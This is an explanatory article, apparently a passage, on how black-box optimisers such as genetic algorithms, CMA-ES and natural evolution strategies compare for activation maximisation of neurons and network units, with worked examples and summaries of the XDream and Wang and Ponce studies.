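# Choosing an optimiser for activation maximisation: how CMA-ES, genetic algorithms, portfolios and other black-box methods compare

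## The search problem and the methods that compete on it

Activation maximisation is the search for the input that produces the strongest response from a chosen neuron in a brain or unit in an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists use it to find out which visual features a cell encodes, and machine-learning researchers use it to interpret the hidden units of image classifiers. The search is usually easy in an artificial network, because a researcher can compute how the unit's activation would change with every pixel and adjust the image accordingly. Nobody can compute this in a living brain, so the experimenter shows an image, counts the spikes, and gets a single score. Methods that work from such scores alone are called black-box optimisers. They include genetic algorithms, particle swarms and evolution strategies such as CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). These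 methods differ a good deal in how strong a response they reach with the same number of images, and only a few studies have compared them directly.

For decades physiologists picked their stimuli by hand. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, give the examples of oriented bars for primary visual cortex (V1) and faces for inferotemporal cortex (IT), near the far end of the visual pathway. Hand-picking gets harder along that pathway because cells respond to more complicated combinations of attributes. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* opens with a neuron that responds robustly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge, a combination no one would have chosen in advance.

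Charles Connor's laboratory replaced the hand-picking with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps high-scoring candidates, recombines them and mutates the offspring. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, evolved three-dimensional shapes according to the firing of IT neurons. Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011), in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, applied the approach to contour shapes in V4, an intermediate visual area, with a sample of 165 neurons according to the abstract. Both searches could return only shapes that the experimenters' parameters could describe.

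Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, kept the genetic algorithm but used it to search the inputs of a trained image generator instead of shape parameters. They ran 46 experiments in the IT cortex of six macaques. Firing to the generated images rose by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal, and the change was statistically significant in 45 experiments. This showed that the search works in a living animal, but it gave little evidence on whether a genetic algorithm was the right optimiser, since the team tried no other on the monkeys and did not tune the algorithm's settings extensively.

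### What the optimiser has to solve

Write $z$ for a latent code, meaning a list of $d$ real numbers, and $G$ for the generator, which turns the code into an image. Let $f(I)$ be the response that image $I$ produces on average. A single presentation then gives

$$r = f(G(z)) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero, and the task is to find

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid z\,] = \arg\max_z \; f(G(z)).$$

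The expectation matters in practice because single responses are noisy. If a cell fires nine spikes on average in the counting window, and its spikes follow a Poisson process, the usual first model of neural noise, then its count has a standard deviation of three. If ten different images all have the same true mean of nine, the highest of the ten readings will be around 14. An optimiser that keeps whichever image scored highest will therefore keep some images only because of noise. Averaging over four presentations of each image would halve the noise, but only a quarter as many images could be tested.

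An experiment can show only a limited number of images. Wang and Ponce put a typical one at 1,000 to 3,000 images over 20 to 40 minutes. In their monkey recordings, each image stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds, followed by a 150-millisecond blank, and the score was the spike count between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. At that pace 3,000 images would take only twelve and a half minutes, so display time is probably not the main thing that limits the number of images. The monkey has to hold its gaze on a spot, which it does in short bouts and only for as long as it is willing. Ponce and colleagues also showed 40 reference images alongside every 40 generated ones, to check whether the cell's responsiveness was drifting. Their longest runs reached 250 generations (rounds of proposed images), or 10,000 generated images, in sessions of one to three hours.

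Those budgets are small relative to the search space. The codes in these studies have 4,096 dimensions, so 3,000 images are too few to take even one test step along each axis, and at least 1,096 independent directions stay untested however the experimenter chooses the images. An optimiser therefore has to make progress from a sparse, noisy sample, because it cannot map the function first.

Gradients would make the search much easier. In an artificial network, backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the unit to the input, so one backward pass gives the slope in all 4,096 directions. This calculation requires every connection and weight, and Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, point out that researchers have neither for the brain. Researchers can instead fit an artificial network to the cell's recorded responses,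 use that network's gradient to optimise an image, and show the image to the animal. Whether the image also strongly activates the real cell depends on how well the network predicts responses to images unlike those in its training data. The black-box approach avoids this dependence by testing every image on the cell itself, but it requires more presentations.

Most comparisons of optimisers use artificial units because recording time is too scarce to test a dozen algorithms on real neurons. Researchers substitute units from image-classifying networks and ignore the gradients that those networks could supply.

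### Why the search runs over codes

Black-box search can also work directly on pixels. Ponce and colleagues calculate that a patch of only 100 by 100 pixels allows about $10^{72{,}247}$ 8-bit colour images, nearly all of which look like static. Their generator produces colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, from a code 48 times shorter. More importantly, a random change to the code alters contours, textures and colours together, while a random change to the pixels adds speckle. When Xiao and Kreiman ran a genetic algorithm on raw pixels, it did poorly for most network layers. The exception was an early layer, conv2, where it did as well as searches using the generators, presumably because the patterns that drive those units are simple enough for both approaches to find.

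The generator in all of these vision studies belongs to a family called DeePSiM, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox published in 2016. They trained each generator in the family to invert one layer of CaffeNet, a near-copy of the early deep image classifier AlexNet. The generator reconstructs a photograph from the activations that the photograph produces in that layer. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) uses the generator for layer fc6 by default. The search problem has 4,096 dimensions because fc6 has 4,096 units, not because the number has any significance in neuroscience.

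A conventional generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator only to fool a discriminator network with images made from randomly drawn codes. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the fc6 generator this way too, but also on codes computed from real photographs. The fc6 generator suits a search for features nobody has named, because codes away from the training points can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no particular object. Rose, Johnson and colleagues consider it more expressive than a conventional GAN for this reason in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021).

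A search over codes is limited to images that $G$ can make, so $z^*$ is the best only among those. Ponce and colleagues found one recording site that responded slightly more, by about four spikes per second, to pictures of an animal-care worker in mask and gown than to the generated images. We can't tell from that result alone whether the generator couldn't make a better image or the genetic algorithm failed to find one.

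### One generation in two dimensions

Every algorithm below fits into the same loop. The optimiser puts out a set of codes, the generator turns them into images, the neuron or unit gives each image a score, and the optimiser uses the scores to produce the next set. A two-dimensional example is enough to show where the algorithms differ. Take a unit whose noise-free response to the code $(z_1, z_2)$ is

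$$f = 50 - (z_1 - 4)^2 - 4(z_2 - 2)^2 .$$

The best code, $(4, 2)$, scores 50, and the origin scores 18. The response falls off four times as steeply along $z_2$ as along $z_1$. Suppose the first generation has four codes, with whole-number coordinates to keep the arithmetic short. The table gives their scores and each code's influence on the next generation.

| Code | Response | Parent probability, genetic algorithm, selectivity 2 | Same, selectivity 0.5 | Weight, simple evolution strategy | Weight, CMA-ES |
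|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 37 | 72% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| (2, 0) | 30 | 22% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 1) | 21 | 5% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A genetic algorithm starts by choosing parents. In the 2019 version of Xiao and Kreiman, code $i$ with score $y_i$ becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{s\,(y_i - y_{\min})}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}\right),$$

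where $\mathrm{sd}(y)$ is the standard deviation of the scores within the generation and $s$ is a setting called selectivity. Their default is $s = 2$. Ponce and colleagues used 0.5, which, as the table shows, leaves even the worst code a fair chance of reproducing.

Suppose the draw picks $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. Recombination builds a child by taking each component from one parent or the other. The child $(2,1)$ scores 42, better than both parents, while the child $(1,0)$ scores 25, worse than both. Whether a child improves on its parents is known only after it is scored. Mutation then adds a random Gaussian amount to some of the components. If it adds 0.5 to the first component of $(2,1)$, the result is $(2.5, 1)$, which scores 43.75.

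Ponce and colleagues used 40 codes per generation. The ten best passed on unchanged, and the other 30 were new children, each of which took about three quarters of its components from one parent and a quarter from the other. The ten survivors were shown and scored again with the new children, which limits how long a code can survive because of one luckily high score. Each component of a child had a one-in-four chance of mutating, with a standard deviation of 0.75. In 4,096 dimensions, this moves a child by a distance of about $\sqrt{0.25 \times 4096 \times 0.75^2} = 24$, which stays the same throughout the search because nothing in the algorithm shrinks it.

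An evolution strategy keeps a mean $m$ from one generation to the next, rather than a population, and samples new codes around it from a Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, the step size. If the same four codes were samples around $m = (0,0)$ with $\sigma = 1$, a simple strategy would move the mean to the average of the best two, $(1.5, 0.5)$, where the response is 34.75. It would then discard all four codes and sample new ones around the new mean.

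This averaging has no counterpart in recombination as described above. In a high-dimensional space, a sample differs from the mean mostly by random displacement in directions that have little to do with the unit's response. Averaging 20 selected codes with equal weights largely cancels those displacements, shrinking them by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5, while preserving whatever the codes have in common. A child in a genetic algorithm copies each component whole from one parent, so it keeps the random displacement at full size.

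The simple strategy has no way to adjust $\sigma$. Once the mean has reached the peak at $(4,2)$, samples with $\sigma = 1$ score $50 - 5\sigma^2 = 45$ on average, whereas samples with $\sigma = 0.1$ would average 49.95. But a search that started with $\sigma = 0.1$ would have taken far longer to reach the peak. The spread should therefore be wide early on and narrow later, and either the user or the algorithm has to change it at the right time.

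### How CMA-ES adapts its mean, step size and shape

CMA-ES makes that decision from its own recent steps. It also adapts the shape of the cloud, so that samples can spread further in some directions than in others. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, is the standard tutorial, and the one on which Wang and Ponce base their description. In each generation $t$ the algorithm draws $\lambda$ codes from

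$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(m_t,\; \sigma_t^2\, C_t),$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix, which starts as the identity matrix $I$ (a round cloud). After the unit has scored the codes, the algorithm ranks them and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best $\mu$:

$$m_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, z_{i:\lambda}.$$

Here $z_{i:\lambda}$ is the $i$-th best code, and the weights $w_i$ are positive, decrease with rank and sum to one. The scores affect the update only through the ranking, so the update would be the same if fatigue reduced all of the neuron's responses by a fifth.

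With weights 0.75 and 0.25, the new mean in the example is $(1.25, 0.75)$. Its response is 36.2, a little better than that of the simple average.

The step size depends on a running record of the mean's recent moves, the evolution path $p_\sigma$:

$$p_\sigma \leftarrow \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c_\sigma (2 - c_\sigma)}\;\; C_t^{-1/2}\, \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\sigma_t} \;+\; (1 - c_\sigma)\, p_\sigma,$$

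$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t \exp\!\left( \frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma} \left( \frac{\lVert p_\sigma \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathcal{N}(0, I) \rVert} - 1 \right) \right).$$

The constant $c_\sigma$ sets how quickly old moves fade from the path, $d_\sigma$ damps changes in $\sigma$, and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum w_i^2$ corrects for the averaging. If successive moves point the same way, the path grows longer than a random one would be, and $\sigma$ increases because fewer, larger steps could have covered the same distance. If the moves cancel each other, the search is probably moving back and forth near an optimum, and $\sigma$ decreases.

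The example uses $c_\sigma = 0.5$ and $d_\sigma = 1$, round values chosen for easy arithmetic. The weights give $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 1.6$. Starting from zero, the path becomes $(1.37, 0.82)$, with length 1.60. This is longer than 1.25, the average length of a random vector in two dimensions, so $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 1.15.

The covariance update uses a second path, $p_c$, which accumulates the same moves without the factor $C_t^{-1/2}$ and with its own constant $c_c$:

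$$p_c \leftarrow \sqrt{\mu_{\text{eff}}\, c_c (2 - c_c)}\;\; \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\sigma_t} \;+\; (1 - c_c)\, p_c,$$

$$C_{t+1} = (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\, C_t + c_1\, p_c\, p_c^{\top} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_i\, y_i^{\top}, \qquad y_i = \frac{z_{i:\lambda} - m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

The term with $c_1$ stretches the cloud along the direction in which the mean has been travelling. The term with $c_\mu$ stretches it along the directions in which the good samples lay. (The full algorithm also has a switch that holds $p_c$ back when $p_\sigma$ is unusually long, and some versions give the worst codes negative weights.) With $c_c = 0.5$ and $c_1 = c_\mu = 0.1$, the example gives

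$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1.16 & 0.19 \\ 0.19 & 0.94 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one generation of four codes, the cloud is slightly oval. Its long axis is tilted about 30 degrees from the $z_1$ axis, so it points roughly towards the peak, which is at about 24 degrees when measured from the new mean. The next samples will have a standard deviation of 1.29 along the long axis and 1.05 across it.

The matrix $C$ has three distinct entries to learn in two dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. The default learning rates $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ shrink roughly with $1/d^2$, so in 4,096 dimensions $C$ hardly changes within a session. Using $C$ still takes a lot of computation, because sampling needs its square root and the step-size path needs its inverse square root. The original algorithm gets both from an eigendecomposition, whose running time grows with $d^3$. The two variants in the comparisons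 handle this computation differently.

Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, one variance per component. In the example it would store 1.16 and 0.94 and discard the 0.19, so the cloud could stretch along the axes but not tilt. Inverting the matrix then takes computation proportional to $d$. Because there are only 4,096 variances to estimate, the method can also learn them faster. It works best when the components of the code affect the response roughly independently.

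Cholesky CMA-ES keeps the full matrix, tilt included, but stores it as a triangular factor $A$ with $AA^{\top} = C$. For the example,

$$A \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.08 & 0 \\ 0.17 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The algorithm samples by multiplying an isotropic Gaussian vector by $A$. It updates $A$ and its inverse directly, without ever decomposing $C$, and a further setting controls how often it makes these updates. The search distribution is meant to be much the same as in the original but to take less computation to maintain.

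### The other contenders

Natural evolution strategies also sample around a centre $c_0$, but they use gradient ascent to increase the average score of the whole cloud. In Xiao and Kreiman's 2019 implementation, the samples come in mirrored pairs, $c_0 + \delta$ and $c_0 - \delta$. With $2n$ samples, offsets $\delta_j$, scores $s_j$ and spread $\sigma$, the centre moves in the direction $\frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_j s_j \delta_j$, towards the high-scoring samples. The spread follows its own gradient, $\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_j s_j(\delta_j^2/\sigma^2 - 1)$, and grows when distant samples score higher than near ones. Xiao and Kreiman also tried a separate spread for every component and found it much worse, presumably because there was too little information to estimate so many spreads.

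Finite-difference ascent estimates the slope by comparing the scores on opposite sides of the centre, then steps uphill by a multiple of $\sum_i (y_{i,+} - y_{i,-})\, \delta_i / \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2$. At the origin of the example, a step of 0.5 either way along $z_1$ gives 21.75 and 13.75. The difference of 8 over a distance of 1 is exactly the slope. If each reading has a standard deviation of 5, the difference has a standard deviation of about 7, nearly as large as the difference itself. Measuring all 4,096 axes this way would take 8,192 presentations for a single step, so Xiao and Kreiman perturb all components at once in random directions and accept a rougher estimate.

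Differential evolution keeps a population of codes and uses the differences between them as steps. For each code, it picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes $a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ is a fixed factor. It then replaces some of the original code's components with those of the result, and keeps the new version only if it scores at least as well as the original. With $F = 0.5$, $a = (1,1)$, $b = (2,0)$ and $c = (-1,1)$, the result is $(2.5, 0.5)$, which scores 38.75. If both components were used, it would replace the weak code $(1,-1)$. The steps shorten automatically as the population converges, though that can take many generations.

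In a particle swarm, each candidate, or particle, has a position and a velocity. Each round, the velocity keeps part of its old value and gains two pulls of random strength, one towards the best position that particle has visited and one towards the best position any particle has visited. Both positions are chosen by remembered scores, so a position that scored high by luck keeps attracting particles until another scores higher.

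The (1+1) strategy is among the oldest evolution strategies. Ingo Rechenberg devised it for hard problems in hydrodynamics, according to *Análisis e implementación de algoritmos evolutivos para la optimización de simulaciones* (2014). It adds Gaussian noise to a single parent to produce a single child, which replaces the parent only if it scores better. In the example, the parent at the origin scores 18, so a child at $(1,1)$, which scores 37, replaces it, while a child at $(1,-1)$ is discarded. Measurement noise causes trouble here too. If the parent's one reading was high by luck, better children will lose to it, and in its plain form the algorithm never measures the parent again.

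Random search draws codes from a fixed distribution, without using earlier scores to guide later draws, and returns the highest-scoring one. Wang and Ponce use it, with an isotropic Gaussian, as the naive baseline. A method that can't clearly beat it isn't extracting information from the scores.

### Portfolios and algorithm selectors

A portfolio is an option when it isn't clear which of these algorithms suits the problem. It runs several of them within one budget and returns the best input that any of them finds. If three algorithms split 3,000 images evenly, each gets 1,000, enough for 25 generations of 40 images instead of the 75 that a single algorithm would get. The portfolio then does about as well as its best member would on a third of the budget. This works well when the members differ greatly in performance and nobody can predict which will do best, but poorly when every member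 is still improving as its share runs out. Some portfolios reduce this loss by testing every member briefly, then giving the rest of the budget to the one with the best result.

An algorithm selector picks one algorithm, or a fixed sequence, before the search starts, using a rule based on properties such as the number of dimensions and the budget. The best-known example in these comparisons is NGOpt, from Nevergrad, an open-source library of black-box optimisers that Facebook Research maintains. A selector can spend the whole budget on a single method, but the result then depends on how well its rule, which its designers worked out on other problems, suits the new one. A score for NGOpt is a score for whatever it picked at that dimension and budget, and it might have picked something else with 10,000 images instead of 3,000.

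## The XDream tests of 2020: a genetic algorithm against two gradient estimators

The monkey experiments of Ponce and colleagues left open whether a genetic algorithm was the right optimiser. Two members of that team, Xiao and Kreiman, studied the question with simulated neurons, first in the 2019 preprint and then in the 2020 paper. They called the combination of image generator, genetic algorithm and closed loop XDream, and tested whether replacing the genetic algorithm with finite-difference ascent or natural evolution strategies improved the results. Both alternatives estimate an uphill direction from scores alone. Xiao and Kreiman took them from research on adversarial attacks, where an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs tries to find an image that it will misclassify.

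The test units came from five layers of two image classifiers, with 100 units per layer. Four layers are in CaffeNet: an early convolutional layer (conv2), a middle one (conv4), a late layer (fc6) and the output layer (fc8), which has one unit for each object category. The fifth is the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, a much deeper network with a different architecture. Every run had a limit of 10,000 image presentations, or 500 generations of 20 images for the genetic algorithm. All three optimisers searched the codes of the fc6 generator.

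### Scoring against the best photograph

A raw activation of 70 may be high for one unit and ordinary for another. Xiao and Kreiman therefore took the best image of the last generation as the evolved image and divided its activation by the highest that any of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs produced in the same unit. They call this ratio the relative activation.

The worked example is the unit in CaffeNet's fc8 layer trained to detect goldfish. The best photograph in ImageNet, a goldfish, gave an activation of 40.55. The genetic algorithm reached 72.42, a relative activation of 1.79. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, the same number of images as the search used, reached only 30.67, a relative activation of 0.76. Showing more photographs would raise this slowly, because the best activation in a random sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the sample size.

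An image with a relative activation above 1 activates the unit more strongly than any photograph in the collection does, and Xiao and Kreiman call it a super stimulus. The ratio has no upper limit, so we can't tell from a value of 1.79 how much higher the unit's activation could go. It isn't safe to compare the ratio between layers, since it depends on how well photographs drive the units in each. The ratio works well for comparing optimisers on the same unit, because the denominator is the same for all of them.

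By this measure the genetic algorithm did well almost everywhere. Its images significantly outscored the best of the 1.4 million ImageNet photographs in every CaffeNet layer tested. They also did so in five other architectures trained on ImageNet, except in the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. This is good evidence that XDream works, but it doesn't show whether another search would be faster.

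### The ranking by layer

The table shows how finite differences and natural evolution strategies did relative to the genetic algorithm in the 2020 paper. The p-values in the second column apply to both methods.

| Layer | Both alternatives, no noise | Finite differences, noisy | Natural evolution strategies, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet conv2 | Worse ($p < 10^{-13}$) | Worse | Worse |
| CaffeNet conv4 | Worse ($p < 10^{-3}$) | Worse | Worse |
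| CaffeNet fc6 | Better ($p < 10^{-16}$) | Worse | Worse |
| CaffeNet fc8 | Better ($p < 10^{-16}$) | Worse | Similar ($p = 0.03$) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 output | Better ($p < 10^{-12}$) | Worse | Similar ($p = 0.65$) |

Without noise, the genetic algorithm beat the gradient estimators in the two earlier layers and did worse than them in the three later ones. The tiny p-values over 100 units show that the differences were consistent, not that they were large. In the 2019 preprint, Xiao and Kreiman described the genetic algorithm as only slightly worse in the higher layers and found the three methods comparable in conv2 and conv4. Both versions therefore report the deficit in the higher layers, but the preprint does not report an advantage in the earlier ones.

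It is striking that the two alternatives moved together in the noise-free tests, and their formulas suggest why. Both work from mirrored pairs of samples. If natural evolution strategies use the raw activations as scores, both methods move the centre along a sum of the form

$$\sum_i (y_{i,+} - y_{i,-})\,\delta_i ,$$

except that finite differences divide each term by the squared length of $\delta_i$. In 4,096 dimensions the squared lengths of random Gaussian vectors differ from one another by only about 2%, so this division hardly changes the direction. What remains different is mainly the spread of the samples. Finite differences keep it fixed at a preset search radius, while natural evolution strategies adjust it during the run.

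In principle the two methods also have different goals, since only natural evolution strategies aim to raise the average score over the whole cloud of samples. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) examines this distinction in reinforcement learning, where optimising the average leads to solutions that still work after small changes to their parameters. For activation maximisation this would mean preferring broad peaks to narrow ones, but that would not in itself protect the search from noisy spike counts.

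The version of natural evolution strategies that Xiao and Kreiman described in their 2019 preprint was also a simple one. Its formula is an ordinary gradient with one shared spread and no covariances. Glasmachers, Sun and colleagues instead update the search distribution with the natural gradient, which accounts for how much a change in the parameters alters the distribution. A poor result for the simple version would therefore not count against more elaborate ones.

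The gradient estimators probably win in late layers partly because they average over many samples, which the genetic algorithm doesn't do, though Xiao and Kreiman don't explain the result. Units in late layers are more selective, so a search has further to go before it finds an image that activates them strongly, and inefficient steps slow it down more.

### How the settings may have shaped the ranking

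All three methods have settings to choose, and Xiao and Kreiman described in the preprint how they tuned them. They started from an educated guess and adjusted one setting at a time, trying four values around the current value and keeping whichever gave the strongest activations. When a full round changed nothing, they made the steps smaller, and they stopped after using every step size on a predefined list. To keep the computation manageable, they used only 12 units, three from the output layer of each of four networks.

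For the genetic algorithm, this produced a population of 20, a selectivity of 2, and equal inheritance from both parents. Half of a child's components mutated, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Xiao and Kreiman then varied each value separately on 40 other units, taken from four layers whose activity resembles that of IT cortex. Performance changed little over wide ranges, but collapsed when they set the population to one, removed selection, or removed mutation. Very high selectivity reduced performance only slightly. The share of components inherited from each parent hardly mattered, so they concluded that recombination is not essential to the algorithm. Most of its progress must then have come from mutating good codes and selecting among the results.

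In the 2020 paper, Xiao and Kreiman tuned all three methods separately for noiseless and noisy units. Settings that work well with exact scores can fail on spike counts. They also tuned the genetic algorithm separately for each generator. They reported no significant advantage from tuning to a specific problem.

The layer comparison has a possible weakness, however. The finite-difference step in the preprint is proportional to the raw difference in activation, so a unit whose activations are ten times as large gets steps ten times as long. The preprint also notes that units in CaffeNet's lower layers tend to have higher activations. A learning rate chosen on output units would then be too large for conv2 and conv4. The genetic algorithm does not have this problem, because it divides the scores by their standard deviation within the generation. If the 2020 tests kept the same formula and the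 same kind of tuning units, some of the genetic algorithm's win in the early layers may reflect a badly scaled learning rate. A test with rescaled activations, or with a learning rate for each layer, would show whether it does.

### Why spike noise reversed the result

An artificial unit gives the same activation every time it receives the same image. To imitate a neuron's variable responses, Xiao and Kreiman used the activation as the rate of a Poisson process and gave the optimiser a random count drawn from it. They scaled the rates so that a good stimulus, defined as the expected best of 2,500 random photographs, produced about 20 spikes, equivalent to a cell firing at 100 spikes per second for 200 milliseconds.

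All the methods got worse, but finite differences declined most and often failed to find a good stimulus. The genetic algorithm still produced super stimuli in conv4 and fc6. It beat random photographs in every layer except fc8, where the difference was not significant ($p = 0.19$). Natural evolution strategies lost their lead in all three late layers, but still matched the genetic algorithm in the two output layers.

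Noise damages a method that depends on differences. Suppose the unit fires ten spikes on average at the centre of the search, and a mirrored pair of codes has true means of 10.5 and 9.5. Without noise, the difference is 1, and its sign shows which code is better. With Poisson noise, the variance of each count equals its mean, so the difference has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The better code then produces more spikes about 54% of the time, the worse code produces more about 37% of the time, and the remaining 9% are ties.

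Averaging over many pairs helps, but slowly. Suppose the true differences between random pairs have a standard deviation of one spike and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.5. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true slope falls to $1/\sqrt{1 + 20}$, or 22%, of its noise-free value. For a sample this small relative to the dimension, the cosine grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so recovering the lost accuracy would take 21 times as many presentations. The estimate from 10,000 noisy presentations would be about as accurate as one from 480 noise-free presentations.

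A genetic algorithm might have 20 codes whose true means average ten spikes, with a standard deviation of 3 between codes. Poisson noise adds a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the readings have a standard deviation of 4.4. The correlation between reading and true mean is $3/4.4$, or 0.69. Choosing parents by their readings therefore keeps about 69% of the advantage of choosing them by their true means. Mistakes between two nearly equal codes are common too, but they do little harm because either code would make a similar parent.

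The contrast depends on the numbers. The genetic algorithm benefits from comparing codes that lie far apart, so their true responses differ by several spikes. Finite differences could gain some of this advantage from a larger search radius, since doubling the radius doubles the difference within a pair as long as the response is roughly linear over that distance. But a radius large enough for noisy counts on a long slope is too coarse near a narrow peak, and the method can't change it during the run. Natural evolution strategies can adjust theirs, which may be why they held up better.

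A count that is high by chance also affects the two kinds of method differently. In finite differences, it lengthens the step in proportion to its error. The genetic algorithm is less affected, because the same count also raises the standard deviation by which the algorithm divides the scores. The size of the count still matters, though, whereas an optimiser that used only the order of the codes would treat a count of 25 the same as one of 18 if both came first in their generation.

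In the preprint, Xiao and Kreiman also let every method average responses over repeated presentations of each image, which meant testing fewer images. Showing each image three times helped only finite differences. The genetic algorithm did better with new images than with repeats.

### How much noise the search can bear

The preprint used a cruder noise model that took the raw activation as the spike rate. Under that model, the best goldfish photograph would average about 40 spikes, with a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of 6.4. In the 2020 version, a good stimulus averages 20 spikes and the ratio is 4.5. Natural evolution strategies performed about as well as the genetic algorithm in fc6 under the earlier model, but worse in the 2020 version. The change in noise scale may explain this, though a difference in tuning could also have contributed.

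Xiao and Kreiman then tested only the genetic algorithm at different noise levels. In the noisiest condition, a good stimulus produced only five spikes, and the responses to repeated presentations of the same images had a correlation of 0.08. XDream still found super stimuli for around half of the units in every tested layer except fc8. As the spike counts rose, its performance approached the noise-free level.

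Neither alternative went through this series of tests. In fc6, both did better than the genetic algorithm without noise and worse at 20 spikes, so the ranking must change somewhere above 20 spikes. A laboratory recording from a fast-firing site, or one that sums the spikes of many cells, could fall on either side of that point, so it is unclear which optimiser would do better.

The weak result in fc8 may be due to units that barely respond at the start. The preprint's noise model converts any activation below zero to a rate of zero. If all 20 initial images leave an output unit at or below zero, they all score zero spikes, and no optimiser can use them to improve. A highly selective neuron with a low baseline rate would cause the same problem.

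### What the initial codes reveal

XDream normally starts from a fixed set of 20 random codes. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the runs with ten other random sets and found that the final activation changed by less than 10% (one standard deviation), with no average gain or loss. The final images differed in their pixels but looked similar.

They also tested the codes between two such final images. In fc6 and fc8, a code halfway along the straight line usually gave a weaker response than either end, though still stronger than most photographs. The runs had either climbed separate peaks or reached different parts of one curved ridge. Averaging good codes from distant regions could therefore produce a bad code, which is a reason to keep samples fairly close together in methods that average them.

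A second experiment started each search from photographs. For every unit, Xiao and Kreiman took the 20 ImageNet images that activated it most, the 20 in the middle and the 20 that activated it least. They used two methods to convert the photographs into codes. The "opt" method adjusts a code by gradient descent until the generated image matches the photograph pixel by pixel. The "ivt" method uses the photograph's activations in layer fc6 as the code. The table gives the gain in final relative activation for each step up in starting images, from worst to middle or from middle to best.

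| Conversion | conv2 | conv4 | fc6 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| ivt | 0.044 | 0.113 | 0.241 | 0.353 |

The effect was not significant in conv2, but it was in every later layer. With the ivt codes in fc8, moving two steps, from the worst start to the best, raised relative activation by about 0.7, or 70% of the activation produced by the best photograph in ImageNet. Starts from middling or poor photographs did about as well as random codes, so nearly all the gain came from starting with the best photographs.

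An experimenter with a real neuron could not know the best 20 of 1.4 million photographs in advance, and Xiao and Kreiman reasonably recommend a random start. But the good starts led to much stronger images, and the genetic algorithm did not find images that strong from random codes within 10,000 presentations, even though the same generator could make them. Xiao and Kreiman acknowledged in the preprint that the search probably came closer to the global optimum in early layers than in late ones.

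### Was the genetic algorithm near-optimal?

In the 2020 abstract, Xiao and Kreiman report that XDream is robust to changes in generator, algorithm and settings, and infer that its performance is "locally near-optimal". "Locally" limits the claim to designs close to those they tried.

Some tests with known answers support it. *Seeing Context* (Xiao, 2023) describes one in which the genetic algorithm had to reproduce a target picture using only a score for how far each attempt was from the target. With 8,000 images, which would take 40 minutes to view at 300 milliseconds each, it came almost as close as methods with full knowledge of the generator. Another test used units in the first layer of AlexNet. These units are linear filters, so the best possible image for each follows directly from its weights, and the evolved images resembled it.

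But these targets are easy to optimise, because every small correction brings the search a little closer to a target picture, and a linear filter has no separate peaks. In the experiments on initial codes, the genetic algorithm fell well short of the attainable maximum on selective output units, which are harder to optimise and more like the IT cortex cells that interest physiologists. The noise-free comparison also counts against the claim, since both alternatives consistently beat the genetic algorithm in three of the five layers.

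Robustness is weak evidence of optimality. If changing the mutation rate makes little difference, the algorithm is near the best that tuning that rate can achieve, but a different kind of update might still do much better. Xiao and Kreiman tried only two other kinds, both of which estimate a gradient from local differences. They did not test CMA-ES, although it was well established by then. CMA-ES averages selected codes and relies on ranks, which addresses the genetic algorithm's inefficient steps in late layers and the gradient estimators' sensitivity to noise, the two weaknesses that the XDream tests exposed. Wang and Ponce later found that CMA-ES outperformed the genetic algorithm both in simulated units and in monkeys. The 2020 tests therefore support the genetic algorithm as the best of three methods for noisy responses, when a good stimulus evokes around 20 spikes.

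## Twelve off-the-shelf optimisers on image-network units

Wang and Ponce tested twelve optimisers from the Nevergrad library, including several versions of CMA-ES, all at their default settings. They gave each optimiser 3,000 images per run, the upper end of what a recording session allows. Two versions of CMA-ES scored about twice as high as the next best optimiser, and two of the other methods did no better than random search.

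The simulated neurons were units from two image classifiers. The first was AlexNet, with units from layers conv2, conv3, conv5, fc7 and fc8. The second was a version of ResNet50, a much deeper network, trained on images with small perturbations designed to fool it. Wang and Ponce chose this version partly because it ranked high on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how closely networks resemble the brain's visual system, and partly because they wanted units that the generator could not easily activate with the meaningless patterns that fool ordinary classifiers. They took units from the end of each of its four main stages and from its final layer.

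They simulated noise by multiplying the unit's activation $r$ by a random factor:
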